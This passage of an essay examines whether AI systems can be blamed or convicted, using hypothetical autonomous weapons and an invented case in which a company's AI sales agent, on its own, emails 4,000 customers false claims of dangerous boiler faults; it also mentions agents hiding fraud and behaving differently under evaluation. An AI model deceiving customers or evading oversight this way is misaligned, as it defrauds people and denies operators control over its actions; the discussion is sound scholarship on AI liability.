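A psychopath is still much more like the rest of us than the incapable weapon is. His life can go well or badly, he knows what it is to be hurt, and he presumably objects when somebody cheats him. If we tell him that his victim minds being hurt just as he would, he may not be moved, but he has some experience that would help him understand. We can therefore blame psychopaths and excuse the weapon without contradicting ourselves. It would be much harder to justify excusing psychopaths for lacking moral feelings while blaming a weapon that has no feelings at all.

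### Whether caring requires feeling

Véliz thinks that only sentient beings, which can feel pleasure and pain, can be to blame. She imagines a moral zombie, a creature that acts exactly like a person but feels nothing. If you asked it to get off your foot because it was hurting you, it would move. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't understand your complaint. She says the same of algorithms, whose "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She thinks you need to have felt some pain, though not every kind, to understand that hurting people is wrong.

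Véliz borrows an account of good and ill will from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Ill will is responding to sinister reasons, and a lack of goodwill is failing to respond enough to moral ones. Taken alone, the second definition would apply to the buoy, which doesn't respond to moral reasons at all. Arpaly avoids this by adding that we can't blame a creature if we couldn't expect it to notice what matters morally, just as we don't expect an elephant to notice legal issues. Véliz further claims that only a sentient creature can notice what matters morally in the right way.

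Semler makes the best case against her. There is a great deal to know about pain besides how it feels. A machine could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain affects what people do. Nobody knows what being an octopus is like, so we already rely on such knowledge when we judge that it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler then describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can say why it did so and why that was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler doesn't think the zombie's ignorance of how the injury felt is a good reason to deny that it is responsible.

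Véliz can reply that the people who judge the octopus case have all felt pain. Semler admits that no existing being understands morality without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Semler also concedes that the argument may not work against theories of responsibility built around emotion, including Strawson's.

Strawson's theory may allow for more than Semler expects. It clearly gives the person who blames an emotion, but that person demands regard from others, and regard shows in what someone is prepared to do. Semler's machine could want other people to be well off and give up some of its own aims for their sake. If that is a real desire, it looks very much like goodwill, and its absence could be a fault. The dispute over Isabella and her party was also about whether a desire can be real without feeling.

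Véliz also argues that blaming algorithms would let the people who make and use them escape blame. That is a serious practical danger, but it doesn't show that the machine is innocent. We can blame the soldier who shot the prisoners and also blame the captain who put him in charge of them.

### Commitments and reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rules out blame for language models on different grounds. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually picking one partly at random. Keshet argues that this picking isn't choosing. He holds that an agent is responsible only if it can take on commitments and treat its actions as its own, so that it can justify or disown them later. We can ask a man to answer for deceiving a friend, but not for hitting someone during an epileptic seizure. Keshet also requires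 the agent's states to mean something to the agent itself, as Searle did. He points out that a model may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and help another justify breaking them, without regarding either position as binding.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but this doesn't settle much, because engineers can turn the randomness off and still have a model that writes programs and carries out plans. His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict human text and that training never involves sampling their own output, which is true of the first stage, but developers now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own output.

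The more basic objection is that Keshet describes the model one word at a time. List's earlier point about cells applies, because a description of a system's smallest steps can leave out a commitment that shows up only over a longer period. If a weapon adopted a plan to spare prisoners, kept to it when that became difficult, and changed its methods after a failure, it would have much of what Keshet asks for. He would probably say that it was only simulating commitment, because he holds that behaving like an agent doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But then it is unclear what evidence could show that a machine had made a commitment.

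Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons, even when they do the right thing. They compare such a weapon to a soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but is a racist or a sociopath. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, however well they followed the rules. The three philosophers allow that this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add in a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life.

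Their argument is about whether armies should use these weapons, but it also bears on blame. A machine that can't act for good reasons presumably can't act for bad ones either. The weapon therefore differs from the racist soldier in an important way, because on their view it has no motive, while he acts from hatred. It is more like the sociopath, and even more like the incapable weapon.

They also argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a complete list of rules. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that this would be a problem for robots because designers program them with step-by-step instructions. Semler answers that the problem applies only to one way of building machines. The 2015 argument concerned narrow systems that couldn't hold a conversation, whereas today's language models learn to discuss moral dilemmas from examples rather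 than rules.

Semler's reply about reasons is more important. Suppose a machine helps a stranger because it believes that doing so is right and wants to do what is right. It seems to have acted for a moral reason, and Purves and his colleagues don't explain why it would also need to be conscious. If so, a weapon that bombs prisoners because guarding them is expensive has acted for a bad reason. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Sparrow's argument and the one from Purves and his colleagues, and concludes that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle.

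### Knowledge and control

Other philosophers ask only what a system can do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He doesn't include feeling among these conditions, and he argues that companies and some AI systems meet them.

Being an agent in this sense isn't enough for blame. A fox is an agent, but it can't ask itself whether it ought to eat the chickens. List tentatively argues that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. On a functional account of this kind, the weapon could be to blame, whether or not it felt anything, if it knew what was at stake, could judge that killing prisoners was wrong, and had control over whether it killed them.

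Semler mentions an objection to the comparison with companies. A company isn't conscious, but it is made up of people who are. When a company is ashamed of a chemical spill, its directors can feel the shame and change its policy. A weapon has nobody inside it to do this. The comparison therefore supports the idea that something other than a human being can be responsible, but not that something can be responsible when no conscious being is part of it.

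The functional account also has to say what control means. A weapon might correctly classify the bombing as wrong without this ever affecting what it does, like the farming robot that never used its own prediction. Such a weapon could not have held back because the bombing was wrong. A machine is in control in the relevant sense only if its judgment that something is wrong can stop it from acting. Other people's lives can then carry weight in its decisions, a capacity the indifferent weapon had and the incapable weapon lacked. So List's approach and Strawson's may disagree less about the three weapons than they first appear to, as long as Strawson's "regard" doesn't have to be a feeling.

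List would let regulators approve autonomous systems for high-stakes uses only if the systems were moral agents or someone had agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the first requirement is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. He thinks agreements to transfer liability work only by applying existing rules about group responsibility, so AI doesn't require new ones.

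### Causing, blaming and correcting

The incapable weapon is still causally responsible for the soldiers' deaths, as a storm can be for a shipwreck, and investigators can establish that without deciding anything about the weapon's mind. Véliz reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call an agent "morally accountable" for any good or evil of which it is the source, and reserve "responsible" for agents with the right intentional states. In their usage, a machine can be accountable without deserving blame, so calling a machine accountable for a massacre may mean much less than the victims' families would think.

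Correction doesn't require blame either. The army could ground all three weapons that afternoon and retrain or scrap them, and should do so whether or not any of them is guilty. It would then be taking the objective attitude, which we can also take towards people who are fully responsible. Correction is meant to prevent future harm, so it would be pointless if the weapon could never fly again. Even then, we could still blame the vengeful weapon, if it was ever a proper object of blame.

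The line between correcting and blaming is harder to draw when the machine responds to criticism. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, replies to Sparrow that engineers could build robots to respond to blame, with something like guilt to help them correct their errors. If this guilt were just a signal that lowered the chance of repeating a mistake, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary retraining. Byrd's trading program, for example, stopped most of its spoofing when he penalised it, but nobody would say it felt guilty.

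Strawson noticed a similar uncertainty in how parents treat small children, partly as creatures to be managed and partly as people they can reason with. The balance shifts as a child grows up. At two, she may stop hitting her brother only because she gets told off. A few years later, she may stop because it hurts him, and be gentle with children nobody has told her not to hit. Engineers could look for the same change in a retrained weapon by testing whether it spares only people who resemble those in its training or also holds back in unfamiliar situations because someone would get hurt.

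## Proposals for judging a machine in law

Courts have to decide cases about machines whether or not philosophers agree on when a machine deserves blame. Legal scholars have suggested several ways to decide them, which are easier to compare using an invented case.

Brightwell, a company that sells repair plans for household boilers, licenses an AI agent from a software developer. Dana, the sales manager, tells the agent to raise sales. For a week it sends customers honest offers and sells almost nothing. Then it writes to 4,000 of them, claiming that an inspection has found a dangerous fault in their boiler. The agent writes in its log: "No inspections on record. Customers who think their boiler is unsafe are more likely to buy." Four hundred customers pay $200 each. Nobody at Brightwell or the developer asked the agent to lie or knew that it had.

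Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user telling an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme. It hires people through a freelance website to register a company and run the meetings, and invents a small religion to inspire the members.

Fraud generally requires someone to knowingly make a false statement in order to deceive. In the Brightwell case, the knowledge and the aims were split between the agent and Dana. The agent had the information that the emails were false and used it in its plan. It would also pass Ward and colleagues' test for intending the deception, because it would have had no reason to lie to customers who were going to buy anyway. Dana wanted more sales but did not know that anyone was lying to get them.

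### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

Companies are artificial too, and American courts have long convicted them. The courts mainly use respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", which attributes an employee's act and state of mind to the company if he was doing his job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. If a salesman called Lewis had written the emails, his knowledge and his intention to deceive would count as Brightwell's. The prosecutor would not have to show that any director wanted the fraud.

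This method relies on a human being's guilty mind, so it fails if no human being has one. The software is not an employee, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that it can't be a legal agent either, because legal agency is a relationship that two legal persons agree to.

A company can also know something that none of its employees knows. In 1987 a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The judges reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Suppose one Brightwell employee had noticed that the agent was telling customers about inspections, and another knew that there had been none. A court could hold that Brightwell knew about the fraud even though neither employee did.

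Mukherjee and Chang write that courts can add up employees' purposes as well as their knowledge, but the passage they quote from the judgment is only about knowledge. It is hard to see how purposes would add up. Two facts can together imply a third, as what the two employees know implies that the emails are false. But if Dana wants more sales and an engineer wants fewer manual checks, their wishes don't combine into a wish to deceive anybody.

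English courts have traditionally been stricter. Krook explains that they attribute a state of mind to a company only if it belongs to a senior person who represents its "controlling mind and will", so Lewis's guilt would not have been enough. Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies of economic crimes. Since September 2025, a large organisation has committed an offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, even if the directors neither knew about the fraud nor wanted it, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. But the software cannot count as the associate who commits the fraud, because it is not a person.

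The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant looks for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. Krook connects her theory with a 2024 decision of the High Court of Australia about a college that had dropped safeguards against enrolling unsuitable or unwitting students. A judge following this approach would examine how Brightwell had set up its sales, and might find that it stopped reviewing outgoing emails because the reviews slowed sales down. Krook thinks that a technology company with poor safety standards could count as reckless. That seems a fair description of Brightwell, and it is easier to defend than saying that Brightwell intended the fraud, because a company that doesn't check its emails may send the same ones as a company that wants to deceive its customers.

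### Hallevy's three models

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is probably the best-known defender of convicting AI systems themselves. He set out three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and Kingston summarises them in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018).

| Model | Knowledge | Desire | Who answers for the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
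| Perpetration via another | A human who uses the AI must have it | The same human must have it | Nobody, because nobody used the agent to deceive |
| Natural and probable consequence | It may be enough that a human should have foreseen the crime | No human has to want the crime that occurred | Perhaps Dana or the developer, but for carelessness and not for fraud |
| Direct liability | The AI must have it | The AI must have it, if the offence requires it | The agent, possibly together with a human |

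In the first model, the AI is an innocent agent, like a dog that attacks someone on its owner's command. In an old English case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. In the same way, Dana would be guilty of fraud if she had told the agent to frighten customers with invented faults. The model works well, but only when a human has a guilty purpose.

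Hallevy illustrates the second model with a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that supposedly identified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into another machine. A factory robot in 1981, when the accident happened, is very unlikely to have reasoned like this, but the example shows the kind of case he means. The model adapts a rule in American law that someone who helps with one crime can also be guilty of another that was a probable consequence of it. But as Kingston notes, the accomplice must have known that some criminal scheme was under way. Dana knew only of a lawful sales campaign, so the rule doesn't make her guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

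Under direct liability, a court would try the agent itself. Kingston thinks this is easiest for offences that require no guilty mind, such as speeding by a self-driving car. Fraud is harder. Hallevy answers doubts about desire by saying that crimes rarely require feelings such as hatred or envy, and that a machine can have a programmed aim. This is a good answer to the objection that a machine can't commit fraud because it isn't greedy. But Dana gave the agent the aim of raising sales. To convict it of fraud, a court would have to find that deceiving customers had also become its aim, and Hallevy's reply doesn't explain how.

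### Finding the intention in the machine

In 2015 Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper and the items it had bought. The artists who created it had given it $100 a week in bitcoin to spend in an online market, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery put on display. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine a similar program that was meant to buy supplies for student rooms but learned to buy Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They would call this a hard AI crime, and the Brightwell fraud is another example.

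Abbott and Sarch consider the objection that a machine has no mental states, so a court that convicted it would be ignoring part of the definition of the crime. One reply is to treat the AI like a company and attribute the mental states of its developers, owners or users to it. Abbott and Sarch admit that this is harder for an AI than for a company, which is made up of people. It is least useful in hard AI crimes, where there may be no guilty human whose mental state could be attributed to the AI. Another reply is that some offences don't require a guilty mind. That is true, but it doesn't help with fraud, because without the guilty mind a false statement may be just a mistake.

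Their third reply is to examine what the machine does, and to say that an AI intends a result if it guides its conduct so as to make that result more likely. This has to mean more than raising the likelihood, because people raise the likelihood of many things they don't intend. The man who put a bomb on the aircraft for the insurance money made the passengers' deaths far more likely, and if that were enough for intent, there would be no difference between purpose and knowledge.

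The important word is "guides". The Brightwell agent sent honest offers at first and changed to false ones when the honest ones failed. If a customer then asked to see the inspection report and the agent invented one, it would be adjusting its conduct to keep her deceived. That would be much better evidence of intention than the fact that its first email made her more likely to believe something false. Suppose the emails also led some customers to lie awake worrying about a fire. The agent did nothing to keep them awake, so it didn't intend that, although it may have foreseen it.

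So on this test the agent could have both the knowledge and the intention that fraud requires. But Abbott and Sarch conclude that courts should not punish AI. They accept that punishment could do some good. If a court destroyed the agent, its owner would lose money, and other owners might be more careful. The victims might feel that somebody had taken their side. However, they worry that convicting machines would confuse people about what guilt means, harm innocent people who depend on them, and encourage the idea that AI should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law on humans, together with wider civil liability, which lets victims sue for compensation.

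The legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor also take seriously the idea that a machine could have a guilty mind. In a 2020 article on AI and criminal law, they divide the mental part of a crime into a cognitive element (what the agent believes about its conduct) and a volitional element (what it wants and intends). This division is nearly the same as Stuart and Kneer's, and it suits an agent that keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in separate records, because an investigator can look for each element in a different place. In Brightwell's case, the log's remark about inspections would be evidence of the cognitive element, and the change from honest to false offers evidence of the volitional one.

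Lagioia and Sartor treat the capacity to be responsible as a further requirement. An agent can act deliberately without being fit to answer for what it does, like the child soldiers in Sparrow's comparison. So a judge could find that the Brightwell agent knew and intended everything that fraud requires, and still acquit it because it couldn't understand why fraud is wrong. Somebody else would then have to pay the customers back.

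### Risky agents without intentions

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would judge AI systems without inquiring into their intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current systems don't have intentions as humans do. They also worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by handing a task to a machine. They would therefore apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do. In practice, these standards apply to the people and companies that make and use the system.

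On this view, a court need only find that a careful company would have foreseen that a sales agent under pressure might lie. It doesn't have to find out what the Brightwell agent knew. It can ignore desire, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Brightwell and the developer would be responsible for the emails, each according to how much it could have done to prevent them.

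American judges already use objective standards to interpret promises, as Rane (2024) shows in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. In a 1907 case, an employee called Embry threatened to leave unless his employer renewed his contract. The company's president told him, "Go ahead, you're all right," and later said he hadn't meant to promise anything. Embry won because a reasonable person would have taken these words as a promise. If judges can interpret a promise without relying on a human speaker's private intentions, they have even less need to look for intentions in a chatbot.

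A Canadian tribunal did much the same in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Brightwell's customers could use similar reasoning to get their money back.

Objective standards are less suitable for criminal guilt. In 1960 the House of Lords held that a man intended the natural consequences of his action, judged by what a reasonable person would foresee. According to Ashton, English law soon abandoned this rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Using the example of defamation, Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual requirements about states of mind protect human freedom, since people would be afraid to speak if they had to pay for every honest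 mistake. A machine has no such freedom to protect, which is a good reason not to let Brightwell use the agent's lack of intention as a defense when customers sue. But Dana would be the one sent to prison, and she does have freedom to lose, so a prosecutor should still have to prove what she knew and intended.

### Operational Agency: the machine as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang also want to hold humans responsible, but they would first examine how the machine works, as evidence about the people who built and used it. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, meaning that a court looks through the machine to the humans behind it. They contrast it with making the AI a legal person, which might let those humans avoid responsibility. Their method examines three features of a system.

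A system's goal-directedness is evidence of intention. An investigator would look at the rewards, training data and instructions the designers gave the system. Rewarding an AI for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence that its developers intended infringement. If they had told it to keep users' attention "at all costs" and it produced harmful material, that might only suggest they were reckless or negligent.

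Predictive processing counts as evidence of foresight. If a system's records show that it flagged a risk, its developer can't easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang compare the developer to a drug company whose own trials had revealed a side effect.

Safety architecture serves as evidence of how much care people took. Here they use a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone is careless if

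*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that tests had shown a 10% chance that the Brightwell agent would lie to customers on this scale, who would lose $80,000. The expected loss is $8,000. If a program that compared the agent's claims with the company's records would have cost $3,000 and prevented the fraud, it was careless not to install one.

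Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph in which people, companies and AI systems are points, and the weight of each line between them shows how much one party contributed to what another did. They apply this to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged in 2024 that competing landlords had given RealPage private data and followed its recommendations, and that this kept rents high. The line from RealPage to its software has a high weight because RealPage allegedly designed the software to replace competition with coordination. In a separate private case, 27 landlords had agreed by November 2025 to settlements totalling $141.8 million.

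The method is strongest in cases like RealPage, where people chose the goal that caused the harm. Coscia's instructions to his programmer were useful evidence for the same reason. At Brightwell, the chosen goal was only to raise sales. The agent arrived at deception by itself, so its goal-directedness is weak evidence that anyone at the company wanted to deceive. A system can also pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, as the game-playing agent did when it ignored the coin. An investigator who infers the agent's goal from its conduct, and Dana's intention from that goal, could be wrong at either step.

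What counts as evidence of foresight also needs limits. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers should answer for risks reflected in their training data. But a language model's training text describes nearly every kind of fraud, accident and crime, so this rule would treat its developer as having foreseen all of them. The agent's log is also limited evidence, because it proves that the agent had the information when it wrote the emails, but not that a human could have read the log in time to stop them.

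Mukherjee and Chang accept that nobody may be at fault if the harm was unforeseeable. Otherwise, they would divide responsibility according to what each party did. Most of it would fall on a user who tricked a well-protected agent into committing fraud, or on a developer who knew that the agent's safeguards failed under ordinary sales pressure. For Brightwell, this would probably lead to a finding of negligence. The method gives customers a good route to compensation, but it doesn't show that a person who gave an innocent instruction intended to defraud anyone.

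### A score for intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions, so that its owners know how closely to supervise it. Evaluators would give it a score from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- purpose (*P*), whether it works towards a stable objective
- foresight (*F*), whether it anticipates what will follow from its actions
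- volition (*V*), whether it starts things that nobody asked for
- temporal commitment (*T*), whether it sticks to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence (*C*), whether its steps fit together as means to its ends

The overall score is the average:

FIT score = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and one that scores 3.6 or more is at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an AI that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer might score about 3.0, which would put it at level 3. They would require the lawyer to approve important clauses. Designers could also reduce particular scores, for example by giving the system less memory so that it can't pursue a plan for as long.

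Averaging the scores hides what matters most for guilt. Suppose the Brightwell agent scores 4 for purpose and 3 on each of the other four dimensions, for a total of 16 and an average of 3.2. Another agent that scores 0 for foresight and 4 on everything else gets the same average and is placed at the same level. But this second agent does not foresee what its emails will do to anyone, so it lacks the knowledge part of a guilty mind.

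A high score for purpose also doesn't show what the purpose is. An agent that worked just as persistently to sell honest repair plans could match the Brightwell agent on all five dimensions. The score therefore measures what a system is capable of, and a court would need other evidence of what the Brightwell agent was aiming at when it wrote the emails.

Chiappetta and Mahari offer the score as a guide to supervision, say that nobody has yet validated it, and warn that a system might behave differently during an evaluation. Humans would still answer for the fraud. If Brightwell had known that its agent was at level 3 and supervised it only as closely as a simple mailing program, the score would be good evidence that the company was careless.

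### Why punishment fits an AI agent badly

Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the people the AI hires would be liable in five scenarios where an AI agent organises a crime. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on what the person knew or intended, and nine in which the party is not liable. These figures overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI itself. But in the scenario closest to Brightwell's, neither the user nor the developer is liable, and neither are the hired workers if they didn't know what they were helping with.

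One solution would be to punish the agent, but Krook doubts this is feasible. It is unclear what the court would be punishing. If it shut down the session that wrote the emails, Dana could open another and get the same result. If it banned the model, it would also punish millions of sessions that had done nothing wrong. An agent may also be able to copy itself, and giving each agent an identity number doesn't help much if its owner can register a new one.

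Krook also objects that an agent has no body to lock up and no guilt to feel. He compares it to a psychopath, whom he considers impossible to punish. This goes too far, because a man who feels no remorse may still obey the law if he wants to stay out of prison. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar point about machines. They consider the objection that penalties work on people by causing fear and pain and by frustrating their desires, and that an AI has none of these. They reply that AI agents do pursue goals, whatever they feel. An agent that needs money to reach its sales target has a reason, in this limited sense, to avoid a fine.

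One proposal is to put a group of agents into an "A-corp", a legal entity that could own money and make contracts, and that has a human owner whom the authorities can identify. A court could fine the A-corp or bankrupt it, and anyone the agents harmed could sue it even if those agents no longer existed. The agents need to have desires only in the sense that their behaviour responds to losing money, so nobody has to decide whether they really want money.

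It is uncertain whether fines would deter AI agents. Abbott and Sarch thought in 2019 that AI systems would probably not respond to punishment. Today's language models can at least read about a penalty and take it into account when planning. Krook suggests that a platform could make agents read about earlier punishments before letting them in. But an agent might respond by hiding its fraud better, as some human criminals do. Retraining the agent to stop lying, if engineers can do that, seems a more reliable way to protect future customers.

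Krook would instead extend human liability. Users would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without a guilty mind, for risks that are common knowledge. He compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, and anyone who knowingly disabled an agent's safeguards could commit a separate crime. Under these rules, Dana might be liable for the emails once it was widely known that sales agents lie. It would be unfair to convict her of fraud on that basis, because people would take the conviction to mean that she had cheated. A separate offence of failing to control an agent would describe what she did more accurately.

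### The law in force

Under current law an AI system is property. Statutes in Idaho and Utah expressly deny AI legal personhood, so a prosecutor there couldn't charge the Brightwell agent with anything.

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would apply to both the developer and Brightwell. They could still argue that they did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault.

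AB 316 removes an excuse, but plaintiffs must still prove any state of mind their claim requires. Customers who sued Brightwell for fraud would have to show that somebody had the required knowledge and intention, while those who sued for negligence would not have to prove that anyone wanted to deceive them. The statute applies only to civil cases, not to criminal charges.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but the Brightwell customers lost only money, so they would have to rely on other rules.

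In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a case proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot, over design features such as the chatbot's lack of age checks. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. Mukherjee and Chang see the ruling as support for their approach, because the court could examine the design without asking what the chatbot intended.

Criminal courts have so far judged the person most closely involved instead of the machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In England, also in 2023, a judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. When he told a chatbot about his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." Krook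 thinks a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime, and the court didn't have to decide whether a chatbot could intend that.

Dana is the nearest human in the Brightwell case, and a fraud charge against her should fail as long as she knew nothing. If customers start to complain, and she reads the complaints but keeps the agent running because the false emails bring in so many sales, she has both the knowledge and the purpose. If she suspects the truth and avoids reading the complaints, American courts may treat her as knowing it, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. That doctrine only replaces missing knowledge, so if fraud requires an intention to deceive, the prosecutor must still prove that Dana had one. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners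 to claim that they didn't know what their program was trying to do.
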